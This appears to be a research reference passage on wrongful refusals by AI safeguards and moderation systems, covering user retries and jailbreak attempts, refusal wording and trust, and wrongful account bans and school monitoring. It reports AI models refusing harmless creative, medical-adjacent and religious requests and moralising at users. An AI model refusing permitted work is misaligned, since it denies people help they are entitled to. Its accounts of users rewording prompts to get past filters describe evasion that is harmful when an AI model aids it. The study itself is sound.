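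Most people who switch tools after a safeguard blocks them are probably honest, because most of the people it blocks are honest. In the worked example near the start, a million requests produced about 5,000 wrong flags and 95 correct ones. If each flag fell on a different person and 10% of both groups switched, 500 honest people would switch, along with nine or ten misusers. Misusers would have to be more than 50 times as likely as honest people to switch before they made up half of those switching. So an increase in the number of people using permissive models doesn't by itself mean that misuse is growing.

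Honest people who switch tools may take on risks themselves. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models can differ in behavior and security in ways that ordinary tests may not detect. But for Hugging Face, running GLM-5.2 in-house kept sensitive data away from outside companies. A tool can be less safe for the public because nobody supervises its use, yet still protect its user's data better.

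Their spending can also make uncensored models better and easier to get. 10a Labs reports that Venice.ai, which sells access to both mainstream and uncensored models, commissioned a new uncensored model from a well-known developer. Volunteers then published 73 repackaged versions of it on Hugging Face. Venice.ai's customers, some of whom may be novelists or security analysts tired of refusals, helped pay for a model that anyone, including criminals, could download.

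## Do wrongly blocked people learn to get round safeguards, or to obey them?

Many blocked people who stay with a chatbot try the same request again. But there is little evidence that wrongful refusals lead honest users to evade safeguards habitually. Two studies of Facebook and Reddit found that people broke the rules less after having a comment removed, though neither separated mistaken removals from deserved ones.

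Wrongly blocked people might conclude that the safeguard is arbitrary, reword the request until it goes through, and treat later refusals as obstacles rather than warnings. Alternatively, they might take the block as information about what the developer allows and stay within those limits. That is good if the block was correct, but a toxicologist who stops asking about toxins gives up legitimate work without making anyone safer.

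### What people type after a refusal

Kireyev used the randomness in chatbots' replies to measure how many people a refusal drives away, and had a language model classify the messages of those who continued. Among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo on the free WildChat site, 78% of non-blank messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request, and 17.3% contained jailbreak-style wording, compared with 4.6% of messages after an answer. Of all their messages after a refusal, 41% were blank, which Kireyev interprets as another way of repeating the request. Across the 13 groups with usable estimates, 58% of non-blank messages after a refusal repeated or reworded the request, and a further 20% tried a jailbreak, compared with 6.5% after an answer.

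These percentages leave out users who sent nothing after the refusal. By Kireyev's counts, about 22,200 conversations in the 13 groups began with a refusal, and 3,046 (14%) continued. Fewer than 3% of the refusals therefore led to a jailbreak attempt in the same conversation.

The true share is probably higher, because people often try again in a new conversation. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) used similarities in wording to link successive versions of the same story prompt on WildChat. When they found an earlier version of a prompt, it was in a different conversation 94% of the time.

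Even so, Kireyev's figures don't show that refusals taught anyone to use jailbreaks. Models mostly refuse riskier prompts, so the people who got answers had less reason to try a jailbreak. The GPT-3.5 Turbo group also included persistent repeat visitors, who accounted for its apparent gain in continued use. When Kireyev compared only different people with each other, that gain shrank to 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

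There is more direct evidence that many jailbreak users had decided to use a jailbreak before they started. Deshmukh and colleagues sorted prompts into 24,291 series, each built on one story idea. In 83% of cases, the first jailbreak prompt in a series was also its opening prompt, before the model could have refused anything in that series. Most of these jailbreaks were therefore not reactions to a refusal in the same series, but some users may have started with a jailbreak because they had run into refusals with an earlier story.

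Repeating the prompt is a milder response. Among the same users' sensitive prompts, 17% of those that followed a refusal were nearly identical repeats sent within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed an answer. The 8% presumably came from people who wanted another version of the story. For the average user, about 36% of the repeats were not refused, so people who tried this had good reason to think that the first refusal was partly bad luck.

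Roughly nine in ten of these refusals were of prompts for sexual or otherwise explicit stories. Models refused about 23% of explicit prompts and 1.9% of the others. Among series without any refusals, a user's explicit series still contained 1.54 times as many prompts as their other series, so some of the persistence after a refusal may be enthusiasm for the subject. Kireyev's prompts all carried some risk too, so neither study isolates people whom a model refused by mistake.

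### Rewording a harmless request

People who are sure their request was harmless describe rewording it. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) closely analysed 130 of the Reddit posts mentioned near the start, along with 3,839 comments. Users of five of the six tools complained about false positives. Some described using jailbreaks to get past them, and others used trial and error. One ChatGPT user complained that it could take ten attempts to work out which words had set off the filter, which used up a limited message allowance.

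These users mostly had to guess what had triggered a block. Image generators that blocked particular words published no list of them, and when people asked a chatbot why it had refused, it often made up a reason. The user quoted earlier stopped using the tool for fear of warnings. Another worried that every forbidden word counted towards a ban, but didn't know which words were forbidden.

Developers' rules are also unclear about whether users may reword a blocked prompt. The developers of all 14 tools that Gao and colleagues examined forbid users to get round the system's restrictions. Yet the developer of one, the image generator DreamStudio, told users on its help page that they could always try a different prompt if their picture was blurred.

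Newer models still wrongly block harmless requests. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tests how well AI models help to design interactive stories. Over several attempts, Claude Fable 5 treated four of its harmless creative prompts as dangerous cybersecurity content. OpenAI's GPT image 2 refused to produce a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Some refusals disappeared when the researchers tried again, while others lasted until the researchers explained more about what they wanted.

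Adding a true explanation differs from disguising a request because it gives the safeguard more information to judge by, not less. Kireyev's category of repeated and reworded requests doesn't distinguish between the two. For some people, neither is useful. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), a study of queer artists, cites earlier research in which comedians struggled because moderation suppressed jokes by members of marginalised groups about their own experiences. If a joke's subject triggers the filter, rewording the joke won't help much.

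Rewording a wrongly blocked question may also make a person look guilty. Anthropic's offline monitoring, for example, checks for attempts to get round its safeguards. A biologist who rephrases a blocked question ten times leaves much the same record as an attacker probing a classifier, so trying to correct one false positive could lead to a more serious one.

### Changing innocent behavior in advance

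On social media, people often change their wording before any of their posts have been removed. Many write "unalive" instead of "kill", even in posts about preventing suicide, because they expect a filter to penalise the ordinary word. The habit can spread by rumour alone, even if people don't know what the filter blocks.

Coded spelling also helps people whom a platform means to stop. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of what happened after Instagram banned 17 tags used to promote eating disorders. Users invented variants, which became more common than the originals and accompanied more harmful posts. Banning particular words can therefore fail badly against a determined group, but people who only fear a mistaken removal may not go to the same lengths.

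Some artists change how they work to avoid false accusations of using AI. A participant in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), another study of queer artists, said that friends who draw fan art now use a more distinctive style or film themselves drawing, though this is a single second-hand account. Honest students whose teachers use AI-writing detectors have a similar incentive to alter their prose or save drafts as proof, but reliable counts of how many do so are hard to find.

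These artists are changing innocent behavior because someone might misread it, not evading a check to do something forbidden. Filming a drawing takes some time but does little other harm. A student who deliberately writes less fluently to satisfy a detector is harmed more, because the purpose of the assignment was to learn to write well.

False alarms can also lead people to ignore warnings. Web browsers warn about sites with invalid security certificates, but the cause is often an expired certificate or a badly configured server rather than an attack. Someone who has clicked through several of these warnings without harm has reason to expect the next one to be false too, and may click through a real one. An AI's refusal has no button for continuing, so getting past it takes some effort or skill. The review of flagged actions in OpenAI's Codex is more like these browser warnings. If nearly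 all the flagged actions are harmless, people may start approving them without reading them.

### What Facebook users did after a deletion

The best evidence that people obey comes from Facebook, where a classifier scores comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hides comments that score above one threshold from most readers. If a comment scores above a second, higher threshold, Facebook deletes it and warns the person who wrote it. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) compared people whose comments scored just above and just below each threshold, as TeBlunthuis and colleagues did with Wikipedia edits. They used 412 million comments that 1.3 million US adults posted in the summer of 2022. Cheng worked for Meta, Facebook's owner.

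The table shows the estimated effect of a deletion on people with no recent violations, with 95% intervals.

| Days after the deletion | Change in comments and posts | Change in comments hidden or deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| 14 | −5.7 (−9.3 to −2.2) | −0.14 (−0.20 to −0.09) |
| 21 | −4.0 (−9.4 to 1.5) | −0.20 (−0.27 to −0.12) |
| 28 | −2.0 (−10.1 to 6.1) | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) |

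People whose comments fell just below the deletion threshold wrote about 13 comments in the following week, and Facebook hid or deleted 0.23 of them on average. A deletion cut commenting by about a third and the number of comments Facebook later hid or deleted by about half. People with an earlier violation, whom Facebook also suspended for a day, had 0.28 fewer comments hidden or deleted over 28 days.

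Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion had a lasting effect on rule-breaking but only a temporary one on commenting. The figures are running totals, however, and about 60% of the 28-day fall in interventions came in the first week. People didn't offset that early fall by breaking more rules later. It is less certain that the effect on commenting faded, because the 28-day interval is wide enough to include a larger loss than in the first week.

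Of the comments it deletes, the classifier is least sure about those just above the threshold, so these should include more mistakes than the rest. But the study doesn't estimate how many deletions were wrongful, and the average effect can differ from the effect on wrongly blocked users. If one deletion in five was a mistake and had no effect on the user, a fall of 0.15 interventions among the other four-fifths would still produce the observed average of 0.12.

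The outcome is also ambiguous because the study measures rule-breaking by whether Facebook later hid or deleted something. A person who learns to make threats in words the classifier misses therefore counts as reformed, and so does a person who gives up harmless sarcasm because Facebook once mistook it for a threat. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no sign that comments bunched just below the thresholds, as they might if people were rewording to stay under them. But they checked the comments that brought people into the study, not those people wrote after a deletion. Coded language could also take a comment's score well below the threshold, where this check would miss it.

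Hiding a comment had no clear effect on what its author did next. Authors may not have noticed that their comments were hidden, since the paper mentions a warning only for deletions. Deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other people in shorter threads. A refusal in a private chat can't have that benefit, because nobody else sees it.

### Rules that people can read

Moderators on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, removed 22,788 comments by hand. The effect of these removals is hard to judge because people often break a rule at the height of an argument and would have calmed down anyway. Moderators took more than two hours to act in about 40% of cases, so Srinivasan and colleagues could compare people who had just lost a comment with similar people whose offending comment was still up.

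The removals made a person's next comment less likely to break the rules, both in the same discussion and elsewhere on the forum. Srinivasan and colleagues found no clear effect on swearing, success at changing minds, or how much people took part. They followed only people who came back, and those who had lost a comment left the forum somewhat more often than other members. They also assumed that the moderators never removed an acceptable comment. The study is therefore good evidence about deserved removals but provides almost no evidence about false accusations.

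ChangeMyView also makes its rules unusually easy to learn. The rules are public, and when a comment is removed, a moderator usually replies to say which rule it broke and how to appeal. A third removal within six months leads to a ban. Few AI tools offer anything similar. Gao and colleagues found that only 5 of 14 tools clearly described a way to appeal without going to court, and most of those appeals covered restricted accounts rather than blocked prompts.

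Research on Wikipedia suggests that people who think a punishment is unfair are less likely to obey. In *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) studied 6,026 editors after their first temporary block. Editors who apologised were less likely to be blocked again within six months, while those who aggressively questioned the moderators were more likely to be. Editors whose blocks moderators shortened also reoffended less, although the typical reduction was only 22 hours. The original length of the block made no clear difference.

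These are correlations, and quarrelsome editors may both protest more and break more rules. Mistaken blocks are extremely rare according to Wikipedia's policy, so most of the editors who protested had probably broken a rule. But if a sense of unfairness weakens compliance, people who did nothing wrong would probably comply least, because they have the best reason to feel wronged.

### When people comply and when they try again

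After a single wrongful refusal, a chatbot user who stays is more likely to try again than to accept it, because she still doesn't have the answer she came for. She can try again in seconds with nobody watching, and it often works. A Facebook commenter has less reason to retry, because he has already made his point and can move on to another argument.

Users are more likely to comply when the rule is clear, the same request always gets the same result, and they could lose their accounts for trying again. Fable 5's original block on biology met the first two conditions. A biologist would soon have learned that almost every biology question went to a weaker model, and could have saved effort by no longer asking. A classifier's random mistakes follow no rule that users could learn, so a person whose shopping list triggers a safeguard learns only that the safeguard is unreliable.

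Rewording a harmless question is also very different from using a jailbreak to get forbidden help. Honest users might pick up skills or attitudes from rewording that make jailbreaking easier, but none of these studies tracked whether users moved from one to the other, and even the Facebook study stopped after 28 days.

A developer could test this with its own records, using the threshold comparison suggested earlier for cancelled subscriptions. Reviewers would first pick out the harmless requests without knowing which ones the classifier had blocked. The developer would then spend six months tracking the people who sent them, linking each person's conversations because many retries happen in new ones. It would record how often they explained a request, disguised one, tried a jailbreak on an unrelated subject, or dropped a subject they used to ask about. People should judge these outcomes,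 because the same classifier would mistake successful evasion for obedience.

Users who had never tried a jailbreak would be the most informative group. If 2% of those who weren't blocked tried one within six months, the developer would need at least 3,800 people on each side of the threshold for an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 3% among those who were. A service with millions of users could probably find that many, even if it flagged very few requests.

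## How do refusals affect trust, and does the wording matter?

In experiments, people strongly dislike refusals, but a few refusals don't noticeably lower their opinion of the whole system. They rate flat denials lowest and respond better when a refusal includes a reason or some partial help. But most participants were rating replies to questions that researchers had chosen, so they had little cause to feel accused, and none of these experiments tracked trust beyond a single session.

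### What the experiments mean by trust

Trust involves a willingness to depend on someone who could let you down. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition, in which a person accepts vulnerability because they expect good intentions or behavior from the other side. Someone with nothing to lose from a chatbot's mistakes may feel confident in it without having to trust it.

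Experiments seldom put participants at real risk. Instead, participants rate things such as how trustworthy the system is, how accurate its answers seem, or whether they would use it again. These ratings can differ from behavior. For example, a programmer may give a chatbot two out of five for trust and still use it every day because she has nothing better.

Trust in a system's competence differs from trust in its fairness. A biologist whose routine question is blocked may decide that the classifier handles biology questions badly, which is a judgement about competence, or that the company treats biologists as suspects, which is a judgement about fairness. A more accurate classifier would address the first complaint, but the second may also call for an explanation or a chance to appeal.

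The AI experiments mostly measure competence or combine it with fairness. Research on social media offers more evidence about fairness. *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (Cai, Patel and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people consider the removal of a post fairer when they get an explanation. A participant in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) complained that TikTok tells people they violated its Community Guidelines without saying which rule they broke.

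### Refusals that admit ignorance

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested the effects of rare and frequent refusals. They showed 599 US adults 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance, with replies generated in advance. One group saw nine true answers and nine false ones. For the other four groups, refusals replaced two or four of the answers. Some refusals said only that the AI was unable to answer. Others added that it couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information.

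Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. The published averages imply scores of about 3.8 for true answers and 3.0 for false ones. Refusals scored much lower.

| Refusals among the 18 replies | Satisfaction without a reason | Satisfaction with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

People therefore preferred even false answers to refusals, but they didn't know which answers were false. A similar calculation puts their average accuracy rating at about 3.1 out of 5 for the false answers and 3.9 for the true ones. They apparently found an answer they somewhat doubted more satisfying than no answer.

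Giving a reason clearly helped when refusals were rare. When they were frequent, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations can't make up for refusing too often. Repetition could also explain the result. People in the frequent group saw each of the two stock reasons twice, while those in the rare group saw each once. The reasons may have started to look like boilerplate, and if so, a more specific explanation might have kept its effect.

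In the experiment, people rated the accuracy of the system's remaining answers about the same whether it refused often, rarely or never. Cautious developers might hope that refusals make the other answers more believable, since a system that refuses when it lacks an answer is presumably more reliable when it gives one, but the experiment found no sign of this.

At the end, participants rated the whole system on 12 qualities, including friendly, competent and trustworthy, and said whether they intended to use it in future. Nahar and colleagues averaged these ratings into one score, because people who rated one item highly tended to rate the others highly too. The score did not differ significantly between the groups. But with groups of this size, the experiment could easily have missed a drop of up to about a quarter of a point. And because the score combines warmth, competence and trust,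 a drop in just one of them could be hard to detect.

Reactions to refusals also varied with how strongly participants preferred definite answers. Before the test, participants rated statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain". Those who scored high on this preference rated the refusing systems 0.41 points lower overall than the system that never refused. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so confident wrong answers were most dangerous for the people who most disliked refusals.

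In these refusals, the system said it didn't know the answer rather than implying that it suspected the user, and participants hadn't written the questions themselves. In the Chatbot Arena votes described earlier, Pasch found that people liked safety refusals even less than technical ones. A refusal that implies the user may be a criminal would probably score even lower, and it might do more harm to people's opinion of the whole system.

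Even the lower refusal rate, 11% of replies, is far higher than most chatbot users are likely to encounter. A short reason could make an occasional false positive less annoying for these users. A protein designer whose work triggers refusals all day is closer to the group that was refused often, and better wording may do little for her.

### Watching a false alarm

Freel and colleagues studied false positives, though their participants watched the errors and weren't accused of anything. The 364 participants imagined working with an AI image classifier, either as military operators looking for security risks or as social media moderators protecting children. Each saw the classifier sort 14 images. It either made no mistakes or wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. In a separate test, other people had judged whether each mistake was severe or minor.

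Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. The average was 3.03 in the groups assigned to severe mistakes and 3.27 in those assigned to minor ones. Trust fell to 2.72 when a severe mistake came last, but was 3.35 when a minor one did. A single minor false positive thus did little visible harm to trust, at least among people who only watched it happen.

Freel and colleagues emphasise the effect of a mistake that is both late and severe. The evidence for this is weakened by their analysis, which included people who saw no mistake at all. Without those people, the effects of severity and timing were each only just significant, and the extra effect of combining them could have been chance (*p* = 0.08). The earlier robot studies they review also disagree, with one finding that late failures hurt trust most and another that severe early ones did.

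They also report that late, severe mistakes damaged trust in the military setting but not on social media. Compared with groups that saw no mistake, trust fell by 0.85 points in the military setting and by 0.55 points in the social media content filter. The second drop wasn't statistically significant, but with only about 23 people in each of the 16 groups, the experiment was too small to tell whether it was real.

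If timing does matter, chatbots have a particular problem, because a refusal can make the user leave. In the experiment, 13 correct classifications could follow an early mistake. But when someone leaves a chatbot because of a refusal, she sees no better responses from it until she returns.

### Flat denials, explanations and partial help

Developers choose both when a model refuses and how it words the refusal. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester and colleagues (2024) compared brief denials with factual, diverting and opinionated ones. They ran one study on requests that the model was unable to fulfil and another on requests that policy forbade. People found the brief denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated replies that diverted them to something else.

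In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) added partial help to the comparison and varied whether the user had a good reason for asking. They asked 480 US participants to imagine a request and the motive behind it. One request was for classic jokes, and the person asking was either a humorist compiling a light-hearted book or someone who wanted to rework the jokes to offend people. Each participant rated eight replies, for 3,840 ratings in all.

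Full answers scored best and flat refusals worst. Refusals that gave a reason or offered help with a safer topic did somewhat better than flat refusals. Partial help, meaning general information without usable details, came closest to a full answer. It reduced positive ratings, such as satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again, by less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

The motive made almost no difference to the ratings. People preferred a full answer even when they were playing someone malicious. Ratings like these can therefore help a developer word a refusal, but they can't show which requests to refuse.

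Unlike most research on refusals, this experiment lets us compare false positives with correct refusals. Participants playing malicious users reacted more negatively to a refusal than those playing harmless ones. Pasch's voting data showed the opposite pattern, with refusals losing more often on prompts that a moderation filter classified as harmless. The votes probably deserve more weight here because the voters had typed their own prompts, whereas someone acting out an innocent purpose has no work to lose and no reputation to defend.

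Partial help, as Zheng and colleagues defined it, looks cooperative but is "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and it never states that the model is holding anything back. People objected to it least, but it was also the style they were least likely to recognise as a refusal. They saw only one reply to each request, so they had little chance to discover that something was missing. Fable 5's hidden safeguard caused distrust because users learned that an answer might be worse than it looked. A model could instead give the general information and say what it has left out, but that wasn't one of the five styles in the experiment, so it's unclear how people would rate it.

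The nine models that Zheng and colleagues tested rarely gave partial help, using it less than other kinds of refusal. Reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training, often ranked it last. Developers who rely on these scores may be training models to avoid the refusals that people mind least.

Explanations might also change what people do afterwards. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) did the best-known research on this, studying explanations for removed posts on Reddit. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025), a later study, summarises research in this area as showing that people who get an explanation are less likely to break the rules again. According to *Who, Why, and How* (2026), explanations can also encourage people to keep taking part, but it is unclear whether they follow the rules or just get better at avoiding removal. Someone whose post broke no rule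 has nothing to correct, so an explanation could only help by making them feel fairly treated.

### Refusals that blame the user

Giving a reason for a refusal can make a false positive worse if the reason amounts to an accusation. Li, Wang and colleagues (*You Shouldn't Have Asked*, 2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the refusals by stated reason. In 70% of them, the reason was that the request was harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong. Another 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the developer's rules, and 1% cited a lack of ability. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a moral reason, the first category, in 92% of its refusals.

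A refusal that cites a rule leaves open the possibility that the user is innocent, while one that calls the request unethical implies that she did something wrong by asking. Some replies went further and hinted that the user was mentally disturbed. When asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and suggested that anyone with thoughts of harming others see a mental health professional. That may be good advice for someone planning an attack, but a crime writer who asked the same question would learn that the chatbot had taken her for a potential attacker.

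Newer models also apologise less. Among the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study, those released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, while those released by early 2026 apologised in 0–4%. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found that chatbots moralised even in refusals that opened with an apology.

All of the prompts in the newer study were harmful, so a stern tone was often appropriate. But a model that wrongly judges a request to be harmful is likely to refuse it in similar words. Li and colleagues analysed only the text and didn't ask users how it affected them. Developers could test this fairly easily because, unlike the decision to refuse, the wording can be randomized without releasing anything dangerous. They could show half of their blocked users a moral reason, tell the other half that a broad filter had stopped the request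 and may have made a mistake, and compare how many in each group came back.

### Refusals in mental health support

A refusal can affect people much more strongly when they have turned to a chatbot for comfort. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals. Only 13 of the surveyed users had been refused while seeking support, so the study can describe reactions but not how common they are.

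One man told a chatbot that alcohol tired him more as he got older. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He hadn't asked for medical advice, so this was a false positive. Afterward, he no longer felt that the chatbot was on his side, and he began to worry about what the company might do with what he had said. His complaint was about the company's intentions, so a rating of the chatbot's accuracy would not have captured it.

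Another user said the first refusals she received made her feel ashamed, as though she had brought up something inappropriate. A third was exploring the ritual use of a prayer when the chatbot told her it couldn't break curses. She found this insulting and blamed Western assumptions about religion.

The woman who had felt ashamed still came to prefer blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject. She said the gentle ones could be easier on newcomers, but over time they made it hard to tell when a safeguard was shaping the replies of the companion she relied on. Her experience is a reason to doubt that the vague partial help in Zheng and colleagues' experiment would stay popular with regular users.

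Some of these refusals may have been right. One man, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later thought it had done the right thing and wished he had listened sooner. Others found such referrals useless or frightening, partly because calling a crisis line can lead to the police coming. The professionals generally favoured referring people to human care, since a chatbot's reply to someone in crisis is hard to predict. But one warned that a person who already feels hopeless may conclude that even the AI doesn't want to help.

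### Does trust recover?

Some of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed eventually accepted a refusal. One user felt betrayed when a chatbot wouldn't help during an online argument, then decided that it was "just a machine trying to be safe", but still felt that nobody could help. Another user switched from ChatGPT to Gemini after a refusal. The professionals pointed out that a therapist who breaks a client's trust by calling for emergency help can work to repair the relationship afterwards, and doubted that a chatbot could do the same.

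The survey also asked users and professionals to judge the effects of refusals described in written scenarios. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, they rated the short-term effect at 3.49 and the long-term effect at 4.07, almost exactly the midpoint. The higher long-term rating is a prediction rather than observed recovery, since Tang and colleagues didn't follow anyone over time.

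The image classifier experiment offers a little more evidence that trust can recover after a mistake. Trust averaged 3.11 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last, and some people wrote that their opinion had improved as the correct results accumulated. One called the classifier a "surprisingly really good AI tool" by the end. But each person rated their trust only once, so the experiment didn't measure whether anyone's trust fell and then recovered, and the 0.1-point difference between groups is small. Some participants in the military setting stayed wary after an early, severe mistake, no matter how well the classifier did afterwards.

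Both experiments were short, with a typical participant spending about 14 minutes on Freel and colleagues' study and 17 on Nahar and colleagues'. Nahar and colleagues also shuffled the order of the replies, so they couldn't test whether a refusal affected how people judged the next answer. The longer studies in earlier sections, which followed Facebook users for 28 days and Wikipedia editors for two months, recorded behavior rather than trust. People can go on using a service they no longer trust, particularly if their employer pays for it. To measure whether trust recovers, researchers would have to ask the same users about the chatbot's competence and fairness separately, before a wrongful refusal, just after it and again some weeks later. They would also have to include people who had stopped using the chatbot.

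## What happens when the accusation is serious?

News reports suggest that people who wrongly lose an account mostly try to get it back, because their photos, contacts or customers are inside it, but these reports over-represent people who complained loudly. The best figures on how honestly people behave afterwards come from US tax audits. Self-employed people whose audits found no extra tax declared about 15% less income the next year than similar people who weren't audited, although some of the audited group may have been evaders the auditors missed.

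### Photographs for a doctor

In February 2021 Google disabled the account of a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's swollen penis for a medical consultation. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022), which identified him only as Mark, also reported a similar case involving a father in Houston. In both cases Google's automated system mistook medical photos for child abuse. According to EFF, a digital rights group, Google reported both men to the authorities without telling them, and its employees went through Mark's whole collection of family photos.

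The police cleared both fathers. Mark's investigation lasted nearly ten months, according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*. He sent Google documents showing that the police had found no crime, but Google refused to reopen his account. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* notes that neither father had regained his account when the Times published its article that August. The police's finding didn't oblige Google to reopen Mark's account, because Google was only deciding whether to keep him as a customer.

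Mark lost his emails, his contacts and the record of his son's first years. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his phone company. Gizmodo reports that without the number and the email address he couldn't receive security codes, which locked him out of accounts at other companies. The damage from a wrongful ban therefore depends on how much someone relies on the account. Someone who asks a chatbot occasional questions would lose little, but a company that has built its product on one provider's model might have to stop work.

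Google filed more than 600,000 reports of child abuse material in 2021 and disabled more than 270,000 accounts as a result, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). We can infer almost nothing about the error rate from two known mistakes, partly because few people would want to tell a newspaper that Google had accused them of this. If Google disabled 1% of those accounts by mistake, which is purely an assumption, about 2,700 people would have wrongly lost their accounts that year.

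### Wrongful bans on Facebook and Instagram

Tens of thousands of people complained in 2025 that Meta had banned their Facebook or Instagram accounts in error, often for supposed child sexual exploitation. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC, whose article *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes users who feared a criminal investigation as well as the loss of their photos. Talon Doak, a music producer in Calgary, lost the Instagram account he used for business. He appealed at once and was told to expect an answer in a day or two, but he told CTV News that he had heard nothing for about 130 days (*Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts*).

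The complaints continued in 2026. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English through accounts with nearly a million followers until Meta accused her of fraud and deception. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta rejected her appeal after a week and told her she couldn't request another review. In September, a Toronto woman, Jasmine Ault, lost a Facebook profile she had kept for 20 years. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on Canadian news reports, says she stayed up for about 26 hours trying to appeal. Meta closed her case within minutes and never told her which rule she was accused of breaking.

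Almost all of these people tried to get their accounts back rather than simply move to another service. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, sent Meta her identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn. Nothing worked until The New York Times intervened. More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. Meta restored one influencer's account, only to ban it again days later and then restore it once more.

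Rodney's case also complicates the idea of a false positive. Meta had accused her over child exploitation material, but hackers had taken over her accounts. If they posted such material, the safeguard correctly flagged the content but led Meta to accuse the wrong person. The same could happen if someone stole a chatbot user's password, and a more accurate classifier wouldn't help that user.

Some people who complain about a ban did break the rules. The Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's decisions, upheld the ban in its first case about a banned account because the user had made severe threats. The case drew more than 750 public comments, according to the Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*. The Board still had what its *Multiple Case Decision* (2026) calls "due process concerns" about how Meta disables accounts.

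Meta says its older moderation tools banned the five accounts the Times asked about, and that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. These percentages don't show how many people Meta wrongly bans. If the new tools are cheap enough to let Meta review far more accounts, it could make more mistakes in total despite a lower error rate. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June.

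Doak waited 130 days, but prominent users seem to get their accounts back much faster. In October Meta wrongly suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement, during a national day of action. The account was visible again after about 90 minutes, though its administrators couldn't get in for several hours. That month Meta also told Brazil's electoral court that a human would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours.

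Suing may not help ordinary users in the United States either. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* describes an appeals court ruling against a Canadian news site that said Meta had breached their agreement by cancelling its Facebook account. The court held that Section 230, a law that protects websites' publishing decisions, covered the cancellation. It is less clear whether the law would also protect a company that bans someone from a chatbot, because the company wasn't publishing the user's messages.

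### When software watches schoolchildren

Thousands of US school districts use software such as Gaggle to scan what students write on school accounts for signs of violence or self-harm. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, examined records from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 caused by homework.

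A little over a third of the alerts were therefore worth raising. That is much better than the 2% precision in the worked example near the start of this reference, presumably because signs of distress among teenagers are far more common than attempts to misuse a chatbot. But the officials could have misjudged individual pupils, and they had no record of the crises that Gaggle missed.

Pupils who write or make art for school seem to attract more alerts. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged about one in ten of the district's pupils in one year, but about one in four at its arts school, according to Value The Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. The principal there called in one pupil over a short story with a mildly violent scene. In Lawrence, the software automatically deleted photography students' pictures that it had flagged as nudity, but copies on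 the pupils' own devices showed that it was wrong.

The consequences depend on the adults who receive the alert. In 2023 a 13-year-old in Tennessee, whose friends had been teasing her by calling her Mexican, replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's monitoring software flagged it, and the police arrested her before the morning was over. Her mother says they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the message as a teachable moment. The software had detected the kind of words it was designed to flag, and the false accusation came from treating a stupid joke as a plan. Two years later the girl was still terrified of meeting the officers who arrested her.

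In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations. Some of those examinations may have saved a life, but the count doesn't separate them from the ones that frightened a child for no reason.

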